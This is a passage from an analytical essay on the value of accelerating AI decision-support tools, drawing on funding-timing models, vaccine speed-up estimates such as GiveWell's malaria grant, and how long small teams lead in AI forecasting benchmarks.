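The corrected ordering value is the product of the chance that the effort works, the months it gains, the probability per month of the event around D, and the benefit b. Doubling any of these doubles the value, but reasonable people could disagree more about some than others. The ranges below are illustrative guesses.

| Input | Low guess | High guess | High divided by low |
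|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the effort gains any time | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Chance per month that the event comes around D | 0.4% | 4% | 10 |
| Months gained, in use | 0.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Cut in the chance of a grave error | 0.1 points | 5 points | 50 |

The range for the months gained reflects what Forethought expects, which is perhaps only weeks or a few months for the most obviously profitable or fashionable tools, but perhaps many months or even years for tools that companies have less reason to build or that are harder to imagine. The range for the event reflects forecasts of transformative AI that differ by decades. The last input has the widest range because nobody has measured it. If all four guesses were wrong in the same direction, the answer could be out by a factor of 36,000.

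This is a common problem in this kind of work. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares extra safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead. Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote Forethought's case for AI tools, multiplied the chance of facing each problem by the chance that a little more work would solve it, which has the same form as the ordering formula. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs, and their median answers made the work on early AI about three times as valuable. But one input, the ratio of the total resources the two problems would receive, ranged from 1.4 to 30 among five people. Combining the lowest answers for every input would make the work on later AI about eight times as valuable, while combining the highest would make the work on early AI about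 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

He worked around this by comparing options instead of valuing each on its own. If the two proposals before the funder aim at the same event and would come into use at about the same date, the probability of the event is the same for both and cancels out, so the funder can choose without settling when transformative AI will arrive. If both proposals also involve the same ministry, much of the uncertainty in b cancels too, and the choice depends mostly on the time gained and the chance of success. The funder can find out about those fairly easily by asking who else is working on the tool.

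The cancelling fails when the two tools would arrive years apart, because b is the tool's benefit if the event comes around D, and that benefit changes with D. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total that the problem will receive. If the danger comes early, fewer people will have prepared for it, so a single tool makes more difference. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* adds that the default odds change as well as the room for improvement. On longer timelines, AI would probably advance more slowly from roughly human ability to far greater ability, so institutions could respond more easily. The 10% chance of a grave error in the example might therefore be 6% if the event came ten years later. A tool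 that prevented a fifth of such errors would then be worth 1.2 points instead of 2.

A mistake about dates does less harm to a spending plan than to a single tool, because a funder's money goes into many projects over many years, while each tool has one default date. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by correcting such a mistake. In its model, a funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines, learns that they are short and adjusts its spending gains 40%. One who learns the opposite gains 20%. These are large effects, but a tool aimed at the wrong date can lose its entire ordering value.

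### When use value is larger

Use value and ordering value are both roughly proportional to the speed-up and to the chance that the effort works. Those two factors cancel when one is compared with the other, and use value is the larger if

p × u > f × b

where p is the probability that the window is open around the default date and f is short for f(D). In the worked example f is 1/24 and b is 2 points. If p is one half, u has to be more than about 0.17 points per month. In other words, twelve months of use in an open window have to do as much good as having the tool in place for the one critical event. With the invented value of 0.05 points used earlier, ordering value is more than three times as large.

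The balance shifts toward use value when the event could come at any time in a long window. If the window is ten years, f falls to 1/120, while p may stay at one half because governments face important choices throughout. Then u needs to be only 0.033 points for use value to be larger. That is likely to be the case for a forecaster that a ministry consults every week. Use value is smaller for a detector for one kind of virus, which does very little good in the months before anyone releases the virus.

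The two values can be added as long as no decision counts toward both. If the critical event is a treaty, its negotiation should not also count among the weekly decisions that make up u.

People who give great weight to the distant future have a further reason to care about the order in which advances arrive. In Ord's analysis, the value of an advancement depends on how much better the future gets but not on how long humanity lasts, while the value of reducing extinction risk grows with both. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, he estimates that advancing all progress by a year is about as good as raising the chance of surviving the present dangers by one part in a million, which he thinks is much easier to achieve. He concludes that work on progress can compete with work on extinction risk only through less direct effects, such as advancing defensive technology or collective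 wisdom so that a catastrophe becomes less likely.

If the grave error in the worked example were extinction, even the fully corrected gain of 0.017 points would, on this reckoning, be worth as much as moving all human progress forward by about 185 years. A figure that large is a reason to doubt the inputs, especially the assumption that one forecasting tool could cut the risk by 2 points. It also shows how much depends on whether an error can be fixed later. Months of use can also prevent irreversible errors, so Ord's result favours tools that reduce such errors, by whatever means, over tools that make ordinary months more productive.

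### Spending the same money later

A positive gain isn't enough to justify funding the effort, because the funder could instead invest the money and spend it later. After the default date, though, the tool would already exist and could no longer be brought forward, so the money would have to go to something else.

Suppose £1 million spent now gains 0.10 points, as in the example after allowing for failure. If the funder instead invests the money at 20% a year, Cook and Corlouer's starting guess for the growth of funds committed to AI risk, it has £1.44 million after two years. But there is an even chance that the critical event has already happened by month 24, too late for the money to help. On average, only £0.72 million arrives in time. To match the early project, later spending has to gain about 0.14 points per million when the event is still ahead.

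If the investment instead grows tenfold, later spending needs to gain only 0.02 points per million. People were debating a similar question in August 2026. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that the philosopher Will MacAskill advises large donors to invest now and give most of their money once AI systems are rapidly improving AI themselves. Investments in AI may do very well until then, and the donors could then buy AI labour to do what people do now. He suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N argues for 30–50%.

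Her main argument is that other donors hold the same investments. She assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to its share of all giving. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, each donor's share stays the same, so the growth doesn't increase anyone's impact. In the worked example, the later million is then worth half as much as the early one, because it might come too late. New donors make waiting even worse. In her illustration, a donor who could provide half of this year's funding with a billion dollars waits until it has grown to ten billion, and by then others are giving a trillion a year.

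Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule gives a small donor the same result, but both are assumptions about how quickly extra money becomes less effective. If unlimited money could be spent on useful AI labour, waiting would look better. MacAskill also makes an exception for spending that lets a donor give more, and more effectively, when the crucial time comes. Carol N thinks this covers much ordinary giving, since new organisations need years to find out what works and to earn trust. An early forecaster building a track record seems to qualify.

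Models of spending schedules also support early spending when the critical period is near. With the inputs they considered likely in 2022, Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% if AGI was likely by about 2030 and hard to make safe. They put actual spending at no more than 3%. In a simpler model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate is 5% a year if AGI is about a decade away, and zero for the first 50 years if it is a century away. Neither model covers tools that someone else would build later anyway, so they support early spending in general more than any particular speed-up.

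Cook and Corlouer also looked at what happens if funders get a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives. If funders can spend 10% of their money in the last six months, the model's measure of success rises by 36%. With their inputs, the prospect of a warning also raised the best rate of spending before it, though a funder might expect it to be a reason to hold back.

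## What have months been worth in past emergencies?

Economists and epidemiologists have estimated what an extra month with a vaccine is worth, because they can estimate how many people a pandemic kills and how much it shrinks economies each month. Nobody has done the same for an AI forecaster.

### Vaccine supply, priced by the month

In early 2021, when most of the world was still waiting for COVID-19 vaccines, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues argued in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) that governments should pay for more factories. The International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to cost the world economy $12 trillion over two years, or $500 billion a month. They doubled this to $1 trillion a month to include damage to health and education. They considered this cautious because an estimate for the United States had put the full harm at over five times the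 lost output. They then modelled how quickly a given amount of factory capacity would vaccinate people, and how much of the harm this would prevent over two years.

By this method, the capacity to make 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) was worth $17.4 trillion, assuming half of it started in January 2021 and half in April. Starting all of it in January would have added $1.3 trillion, so delaying half of the capacity cost the world more than $400 billion a month.

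Vaccine makers received little of this value. Adding capacity for one more course a year was worth $576 to $989 to the world, while buyers paid $6 to $40 per course. A company with a contract for a fixed number of courses earns the same whether it delivers them quickly or slowly, and delivering slowly takes a smaller, cheaper factory. Companies would have supplied the vaccine eventually, but had little reason to do it as fast as people needed.

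The value of extra capacity also depended on how much others were going to supply anyway. Castillo and colleagues estimated what another billion courses a year would add to three different baselines:

| Capacity others supply (courses a year) | Benefit if the extra billion starts in April 2021 | Benefit if it starts in July 2021 | Time saved in vaccinating 70% of the world (April start) |
|---|---|---|---|
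| 2 billion | $1.94 trillion | $1.27 trillion | 10.2 months |
| 3 billion | $0.99 trillion | $0.58 trillion | 5.0 months |
| 4 billion | $0.54 trillion | $0.26 trillion | 2.9 months |

When others supply twice as much, the extra billion loses almost three quarters of its value. A three-month delay also removes a larger share of the remaining benefit, up from about a third in the first row to half in the last.

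This makes it hard to claim credit for a speed-up. The economist Alex Tabarrok had urged governments to sign contracts with vaccine makers in advance. In *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he valued those contracts at $2.4 trillion if they had raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses. That increase is an assumption, because nobody knows how much capacity the companies would have built without the contracts.

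The authors were advocates for spending more, so their assumptions need checking. Counting only lost output, and ignoring health and education, halves every benefit, but an extra course of capacity from April is still worth about $495, far above the price. A less plausible assumption is that countries would use all the capacity until they had vaccinated 70% of the world. More than 90 countries had not vaccinated even 40% of their people by the end of 2021, because vaccines reached them late and roll-out was slow.

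Deaths give another measure, which doesn't require pricing a life. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, used excess deaths in 180 countries and territories to fit a model of how the virus spreads. They then moved every country's vaccination campaign 232 days earlier, to 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Each campaign kept its real pace, so this matches Ord's description of shifting a curve sideways. If governments had kept the same restrictions in place, the earlier start would have averted 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 1.1 million for each month gained. This is an average, and because infections come in waves, some months would have been worth far more than others.

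Governments would probably have used an early vaccine to reopen sooner. When Barnsley and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of deaths averted fell by almost a third, to 5.76 million, while countries between them spent 12,600 fewer days under restrictions. With an early vaccine, unlimited manufacturing and stronger health systems together, the estimate rose to 11.01 million.

### The trial that missed its window

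To test whether a vaccine works, researchers normally give it to thousands of people, give a placebo to thousands more, and wait until enough of them catch the disease in daily life. In a human challenge trial, researchers infect the volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and less time.

Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020), in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, proposed human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines at the end of March 2020. Researchers would give about 100 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 either a vaccine or a placebo, then expose them to the virus and keep them in isolation. If the vaccine protected them, at least 3,000 more people would receive it in a study of short-term safety. Eyal and his colleagues thought this could save several months, and that every week of delay would mean many thousands more deaths. Their case depended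 on the vaccine arriving before the epidemic had passed, and on the challenge method being ready before most vaccines were ready for large trials. They expected the preparatory studies to take perhaps several weeks.

*Evaluating use cases for human challenge trials in accelerating SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development* (Nguyen, Bakerlee and colleagues, 2021) examines the preparation in detail and gives a much longer estimate. Making the virus in a specialised plant, testing it for contamination and getting regulatory approval would take about four months at best. Finding the right dose, by infecting a few people with very little virus and gradually increasing the amount, would take about four more months, and the trial itself about two. All but one of the team were affiliated with 1Day Sooner, which campaigns for people who want to volunteer for such trials, so they had little reason to exaggerate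 the delay. They concluded in mid-2020 that challenge trials were unlikely to help any vaccine already in human testing. A working group at the US National Institutes of Health was more pessimistic. It expected the preparation to take one to two years and judged large ordinary trials to be the fastest route, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH group weighs role of human challenge studies for SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development* (2020).

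Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated several kinds of trial, all starting on 1 August 2020, and estimated how many American deaths each would avert. The main alternative to the challenge trial was an adaptive trial, an ordinary trial in which researchers check the results every 30 days and stop as soon as they are clear. In one set of simulations, where the vaccine was 50% effective and people cut their contacts when deaths rose, the adaptive trial averted about 26,000 deaths. A challenge trial that took 30 days to set up finished a month sooner than the adaptive trial and averted about 34,000. One that took 90 days to set up finished a month later than the adaptive trial and averted about 18,000, which is 16,000 fewer than with 30 days of preparation.

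The speed of the epidemic also affected the comparison, because an ordinary trial ends sooner when the virus spreads fast and participants catch it quickly. A challenge trial therefore has its clearest advantage when infections are rare, which is also when finishing a month earlier saves the fewest lives. When Berry and colleagues assumed that strict restrictions would continue until infections stopped, even the 90-day challenge trial came out ahead, but by only about 500 deaths.

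The real trials were faster than any of the simulated ones. Berry and colleagues expected approval in March 2021 at the earliest with the quickest challenge trial, and in April or later with an adaptive trial. In Barnsley and colleagues' model, real vaccination starts on 8 December 2020. The default date, which assumed an adaptive trial, was therefore too late by nearly four months or more. The challenge trial looked a month faster than the adaptive trial, but it would have led to approval about three months after people began receiving the vaccine.

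The first challenge study of COVID-19 began in March 2021, with a handful of volunteers in isolation at the Royal Free Hospital in London. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*, a review of vaccine methods, puts the British government's support at more than $45 million. The review presents the study as a response to an open letter that more than 100 scientists and others signed in October 2020. But Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London said at a meeting recorded in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* that the government commissioned it in early 2020. Either way, the first volunteers arrived about three months too late to speed up the first vaccines.

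An earlier start would not easily have fixed this. On Nguyen and colleagues' fastest timeline, preparation and trial together take ten months. To have results by 8 December 2020, someone would have had to begin by about 8 February, four weeks after the genome appeared and seven weeks before Eyal and colleagues published their proposal. To gain several months, they would have had to begin before anyone had identified the virus.

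The study lost its original purpose but was still useful. Researchers who infect volunteers know exactly when each infection began and can follow it from the first hours, which is rarely possible with infections caught in daily life. Chiu said the study set out to examine, among other things, early immune responses, the rise and fall of the virus in the body, and the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Researchers might also use the method to test later vaccines.

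The spending may have been reasonable even though it gained no time. In mid-2020, Nguyen and colleagues thought it quite possible that no vaccine would have worked by the end of the year, in which case a challenge method would have helped to test the next ones. If bringing half of the world's vaccine supply forward by a month is worth $400 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so is worth $400 million, about nine times the government's $45 million. This estimate leaves out the risk to the volunteers. The philosopher Nicholas Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, objected to reasoning from possibilities alone, because the case for infecting people on purpose also requires some expectation that a faster vaccine will follow.

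### A funder that paid for a year

GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, faced a simpler version of the problem in January 2022. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi had tried out the malaria vaccine RTS,S in some districts and kept neighbouring districts without it for comparison. The World Health Organization (WHO) had since recommended the vaccine, and the comparison districts were due to get it once Gavi, the international fund that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, was ready. GiveWell recommended a grant of about $5 million to PATH, a global health charity, to help the three health ministries start vaccinating in those districts sooner.

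GiveWell had to estimate when the vaccine would have arrived without the grant. It started from two timelines that WHO had drawn up with the other organisations involved, one with extra funding and one without, and adjusted both by judgement to allow for optimism and pandemic delays. A Gavi employee told GiveWell that support could not come before December 2023. GiveWell also accepted PATH's word that no other donor would step in. This gave a default date of January 2024 without the grant and a target of January 2023 with it, a speed-up of one year.

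GiveWell saw that the greatest threat was anything that would delay the fast schedule but not the default one. It also worried that the grant might slow Gavi down by relieving the pressure on it to reach those districts. Before the work began, GiveWell wrote down the probability that each schedule would start on time.

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) compared these expectations with what happened. Malawi started in November 2022, Ghana in February 2023 and Kenya in March 2023, so they gained 14, 11 and 10 months against a default start of January 2024. Kenya's general election had delayed preparations there, and GiveWell thought it should have foreseen this. According to official figures, 69% of eligible children received three doses in 2023, against a forecast of about 50%. GiveWell had not paid for an independent survey, and it knew that official figures can be too high because local health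 offices have targets to meet.

GiveWell then asked again about the default date. The head of Gavi's malaria vaccine programme called January 2024 a conservative estimate of the earliest possible start. WHO staff who had overseen the roll-out also thought January 2024 likely, but said the last quarter of 2023 might have been possible, which would reduce the gain by up to three months. They described the work that ministries would otherwise have done later, such as training health workers and reprinting vaccination cards. They also said that updating their guidance during the roll-out may have helped other countries prepare, a benefit nobody had planned.

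GiveWell forecast an 80% chance that Gavi-supported vaccination would start in at least one country's comparison districts by 1 January 2024, but it started in none. Perhaps Gavi would have been late anyway, in which case the grant gained more than a year. Or perhaps Gavi had less reason to hurry once PATH had started, as GiveWell had feared. Once an effort succeeds, nobody can observe when the same result would have come without it.

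GiveWell estimated the benefit by comparing the vaccination coverage that followed the grant with a scenario in which the same coverage came a year later. Its best guess was that the grant had been 14 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a plausible range of 12 to 16. Its usual threshold is 10 times. The range is narrow partly because GiveWell didn't revisit how much malaria there was or how well the vaccine worked. GiveWell said it had not spoken to people in the three countries and should have, although in 2022 it had reported conversations with two of the health ministries.

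### What carries over to decision tools

Other people's supply affects the value of AI tools as much as that of vaccines. If a ministry is about to get three good forecasting tools, getting a fourth early adds little, and each month of delay removes a larger share of that small benefit. Castillo and colleagues argued that a less effective vaccine now can be better than a more effective one later. This argument for speed over quality applies less well to AI tools, because a weak vaccine usually still gives some protection, but a weak forecasting tool may lead a minister to a worse decision than no tool at all.

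GiveWell's method for estimating the default date works best when one organisation controls that date. The few available doses of RTS,S came through Gavi, so a funder could ask Gavi. No single organisation controls the date for a forecasting tool, and the rival may be a company that keeps its plans secret or a team that does not exist yet. The method should still work for the later steps, because a ministry can say when it expects to approve new software and what might bring that date forward. Even then, a funder would be wise to write down its estimate first and ask again afterwards.

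The value of each month is much harder to carry over to an AI tool. GiveWell could rely on a trial in which four doses of RTS,S cut malaria cases by 36% over about four years, and on figures for how many children catch malaria. No trial has shown how many grave errors a government avoids when its forecasts improve by a given amount. Such errors are too rare to measure this way, and nobody sees what a minister would have decided without the tool. People in 2021 also knew they were in an emergency, while a team building a decision tool has to guess when its critical period will come.

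Small effects are hard to measure even for vaccines. The first PATH grant was unusually easy to assess because coverage in the comparison districts started at zero. Two years later, in *PATH — Technical Assistance to Support Malaria Vaccines Rollout* (2024), GiveWell considered further support for malaria vaccine roll-outs and expected an effect so small that it would be hard to measure even with accurate data. Adding a forecaster to a ministry's existing advisers is more like the second grant than the first.

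The vaccine figures are useful for decisions that lead to harm people can count. If a forecaster had persuaded governments to have an extra billion courses of capacity running in April 2021 instead of July, this would have been worth about $413 billion by Castillo and colleagues' estimate, with 3 billion courses from other suppliers. Raising the chance of that decision by one percentage point, an invented figure, would have been worth about $4 billion. A funder could get closer to the real figure by asking officials to record their intended decision before they see a forecast, then comparing it with what they decide afterwards. Over many small decisions, the comparison would show how often the tool changes their minds, but it would show whether the changes were for the better only where someone can count the results.

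## How much time can a small effort gain, and how long does the lead last?

The malaria grant gained about a year, and GiveWell could estimate the gain because one organisation largely controlled when the work would have happened without the grant. A team that builds an AI tool competes with companies whose plans it can't see, and the time it gains depends on how much those companies want to build the same thing.

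Forethought expects gains of perhaps weeks or a few months for lucrative or fashionable applications, and many months or even years for neglected ones. These are guesses, unsupported by worked cases.

A speed-up is how much sooner people get a tool than they would have without the team that built it, and it can be longer or shorter than the team's lead over rivals. Suppose a team releases a fact-checker in January and a company releases an equally good one in May, giving the team a four-month lead. If the company would have finished in May regardless, the speed-up is also four months. If the company used the team's published method and would otherwise have finished in September, the speed-up is eight months. If the team's plans deterred a start-up that would have finished in February, the speed-up is only one month. Leaderboards and launch dates show only leads, so estimating a speed-up also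 requires judging what rivals would have done without the team.

### Why leads close

Forethought thinks it is hard to give any application a strong and lasting boost. The reasons an effort may gain no time also explain why a lead closes. For example, if banks already pay several companies to forecast interest rates, one more company does little to speed up progress in forecasting them.

Investors may also adjust to what the team does. When a charity releases a free fact-checker, a fund that was about to back a similar start-up may decide the idea is no longer profitable and invest elsewhere. Total effort on fact-checking then falls back towards its old level, and the charity has to keep spending to hold its position. But the adjustment is slow, which leaves time for the tool to do some good.

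Automation also shortens the lead, since a job that takes five engineers six months today might take an AI system a weekend two years from now. Early users would still have had the tool in the meantime, but the team's effort would make no difference after that weekend.

A new model can make work on an AI tool useless before anyone benefits from it. A team might spend eight months teaching a model to break questions into steps, only to find that the next model does this unprompted or responds badly to the instructions. Forethought therefore advises builders to aim for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and to prefer general assets such as good datasets over improvements that fit only one model.

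Forethought also suggests that a small team may persuade companies to build better negotiation aids by showing that one works. The team would then lose its lead, but the total speed-up would be larger.

Forethought still expects a worthwhile gain if the tool arrives at a crucial time or if the lead lasts reasonably long, perhaps because early progress makes later progress easier. In either case, the team must first have gained some time.

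### If companies will build it anyway

In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, published by 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2025) considers the objection that someone who wants to do good could leave decision-support tools to the large companies and make a career in something else. Qureshi partly accepts this, since a project that companies already have a reason to build will probably make less difference.

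Its first reply is that a project may deliver a tool before anyone else does. Even if a rival overtakes it, the project may still have attracted investment or produced knowledge that brings later tools forward. Waiting for the companies could also mean getting good tools only after AI has reached human level, when it may be too late to use them to avoid a catastrophe.

This reply depends on an early project drawing others in, whereas Forethought's point about investors is that it may push them out. Both happen, and which effect is larger probably depends on what others learn from the project. Rivals have a reason to enter if the team publishes its methods and shows that people will pay, and a reason to stay away if it gives away a finished product and keeps its methods secret.

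The second reply is to choose work that the market neglects. Companies may build AI forecasters for financial trading, but Qureshi sees much less commercial pressure to build tools that predict other things or help people reason about ethics.

Qureshi also argues that products often lag behind the technology that makes them possible, citing the mRNA technology in some COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers had proven it in the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could make a COVID-19 vaccine before the virus existed. It does suggest that a working technology can go years without a major product when companies see no urgent demand.

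Qureshi would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people do this work at this stage, while Forethought thinks that around 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on it. The more people join, the less time each is likely to gain, at least if they crowd into the same few tools.

### What small teams have added to AI forecasters

Forecasting is the best place to check these claims, because anyone can score a forecast once the event has happened. Builders of forecasting tools mostly start with a model that anyone can buy and add scaffolding. Scott Alexander describes one such tool, made by the start-up FutureSearch, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked it how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three AI subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes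 it answered 7%.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 Schoenegger and Park found GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who always answers 50%. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news, reasoned in a set structure, and came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. Another group that year matched a crowd of 925 people over a three-month tournament by combining the forecasts of twelve models, a method far easier to copy than the news-searching system.

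The longest record comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that has run tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots, since 2024. The bots answer questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so they can't have seen the answers in training. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which differ mainly in the underlying model. They read a summary of the news and follow a simple prompt that has hardly changed since the first tournament, so they show what a developer can get from each new model with little extra work.

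The last column of the table compares a team of the leading bots with a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Placing of a leading house bot | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 4th | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 6th | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 1st | −17.7 |
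| April–June 2025 | 2nd | −20.0 |
| Autumn 2025 | 10th | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | outside the top 10 | −1.25 |

In early 2025, Metaculus' own bot, which used a single prompt and OpenAI's o1 model, won its AI benchmarking tournament against outside developers who had put in more work, partly because most of them chose cheaper models. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* also describes a hobbyist whose scaffolding lifted the older GPT-4o and its smaller version to 8th place. Metaculus' own GPT-4o bot came 44th, second to last. Metaculus concluded that scaffolding and the model both matter, but that the model matters more.

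That GPT-4o bot had come 4th in its first season. In its second, about half a year later, it came 17th, near the bottom, because its developers had left it much as it was while the field improved.

The situation had changed by the end of 2025. After surveying 39 developers, Metaculus reported that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the best models. In spring 2026 outside developers took the top ten places. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research tools in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, though Metaculus doesn't claim to know which part helped.

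Better models alone do not seem to explain the change. Among Metaculus's own house bots that spring, the one using o3, which had come 2nd a year earlier, scored 8.5, and the one using the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, with wide margins of error. The GPT-5.1 bot scored 11.3, which is too uncertain to count as a clear improvement. With a simple prompt, a year of new models had brought little measurable progress, while the best outside developers had moved well ahead.

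Only one house bot finished in the top 20, so at most 19 of the 111 outside bots beat it. At least 92 developers did no better than a bot with a one-page prompt, which suggests that they gained no time. Some of their bots were probably hobby projects, and others answered too few questions to rank highly. Even so, a funder who backed an outside bot at random would have had at most a 17% chance of beating the best house bot. Money and staff did not explain which bots did best, at least in 2025. In the second quarter, the three best outside bots came from students or hobbyists, who finished just ahead of the start-ups, according to Metaculus.

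Tournaments can't isolate the effect of scaffolding, because developers choose their own models. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tests it directly by giving the same models two kinds of scaffolding. In the standard method, the model searches and thinks, while in the other it starts from a base probability and adjusts it factor by factor, with evidence for each step. The factor-by-factor method did better with every model tested. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini using this method beat the full GPT-5.4 using the standard one. The method's own developers ran the test, however, and many bot makers in a Metaculus survey thought extra structure tends to hurt, though few had been able to test this properly.

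### From scores to months

Scores measure how far ahead a system is, but the value of building it early depends on how long others would take to catch up. Several rough ways to estimate that time give different answers.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised forecasters, but gives no method for this estimate.

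ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test comparing AI with superforecasters (the people with the best forecasting records), gives a second estimate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a specialised system was statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench and well ahead of o3, the best model its developers could fairly test without modification. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result for AI more generally. If general models had reached that level on their own, the specialised system was about eight months ahead. However, the two results rest on different questions, and the AIA team calls ForecastBench relatively easy.

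The Metaculus tournaments give a third estimate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) found the ten best bots almost level with the professionals, at −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The best ten had scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, so they passed −12 between those dates. This puts the full team in summer 2026 between about four months and a little over a year behind the best ten, assuming that the professionals were equally good and the questions equally hard each season.

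These figures roughly agree, and they suggest that the best specialised forecasters lead by about half a year to a year. This is longer than Forethought's range for lucrative applications, even though forecasting has become lucrative. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer behind the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Rewards like that should attract competitors and shorten the lead.

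The lead is also over general models, and a single team speeds things up by much less. Preseen, FutureSearch and the British start-up Mantic all sell AI forecasts, so if one of them had never existed, the others would have supplied nearly the same thing at nearly the same time. Another team that matched them would have brought such forecasts forward by perhaps a few weeks, or not at all.

A small effort may gain more time on questions that no market rewards. Alexander points out that officials often need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if they adopt a policy. About a year before his essay, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The companies already offer conditional forecasts, but nobody has shown how good they are, and the institute was still working on a test. A team that made them reliable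 might do so well before someone else would have. This is a guess, but it fits Forethought's reasoning, since traders gain less than officials do from knowing the effect of a policy that nobody has adopted.

### Research assistants and puzzles

Elicit, an AI research assistant launched by the research lab Ought, had a longer lead. By April 2022 it could take a research question, find relevant papers and summarise them in a table. Google released Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report with references, in December 2024, and OpenAI released its own version in February 2025. That puts Elicit 32 months ahead of Google and 34 months ahead of OpenAI.

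The speed-up was almost certainly shorter. The large companies' tools search far more widely and write whole reports, so they are not a later version of the same tool. Other start-ups, such as Consensus, were offering AI answers drawn from research papers long before December 2024, so without Elicit, researchers would probably have got something similar from one of them. Nobody has estimated how much sooner Elicit brought such tools into use, and it could be a few months or more than a year.

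Still, a small group reached users years before the large companies offered anything comparable. In 2022 the models were weak, and much of the work was finding papers and arranging the results so that a researcher could check them. The companies with the best models were not yet doing that work.

A lead can also last only days. ARC-AGI-2 tests whether an AI system can infer the rule behind a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. On 3 February 2026 a system by the developer Johan Land had the top score, 72.9%. Nine days later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was reported to have scored 84.6%.

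Land's nine-day benchmark lead is weak evidence of how long a useful tool would stay ahead. A high score on puzzles doesn't give anyone a product to use, and nobody was waiting to make a decision with Land's solver. Benchmarks can also understate a tool's lead. Elicit might have scored below a newer general model on a reasoning test and still been the better tool for a researcher who needed to check 50 papers.

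### How little anyone knows about default dates

Experts disagree about when general AI models will match the best human forecasters, and about whether they already have, even though forecasting has public scores, hundreds of questions a season and several organisations tracking the results. In other fields, it is probably at least as hard to estimate when someone else would have built a tool.

In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that models on its standard prompt could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably already matched superforecasters. Alexander expected general models to match top humans by the end of 2026. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind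 models stood above the typical superforecaster on ForecastBench's preliminary table in March 2026, but only one did by April, as more events were decided. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the company has not found AI equal to superforecasters in its client work, though from a small sample.

Suppose a team of specialised bots drew level with the professionals around April 2026, as the spring tournament roughly showed. If general models did the same in July, the bots' lead was three months. If they do so in December, it was eight months, and if Metaculus's projection is right, it was over a year. These estimates differ by a factor of four or more, even though this is one of the most closely measured AI abilities. The lead would probably be harder to estimate for a tool that checks compliance with a treaty, because there is no leaderboard and perhaps no second team to ask.

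Estimates of default dates may also tend to be too late. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, though some experts don't accept that there is a problem. In the summer of 2026, the forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts this among their misses. If people keep expecting AI abilities to arrive later than they do, they will also set default dates too late and overestimate how much time their projects gain. The COVID-19 trial planners made the same kind of mistake about vaccines.

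Builders are also likely to overestimate their lead, because they know their own plans in detail and almost nothing about rivals that haven't announced themselves. A funder could roughly correct for this by halving a team's estimate, but no study shows what the right correction is.

### Work that outlasts the next model

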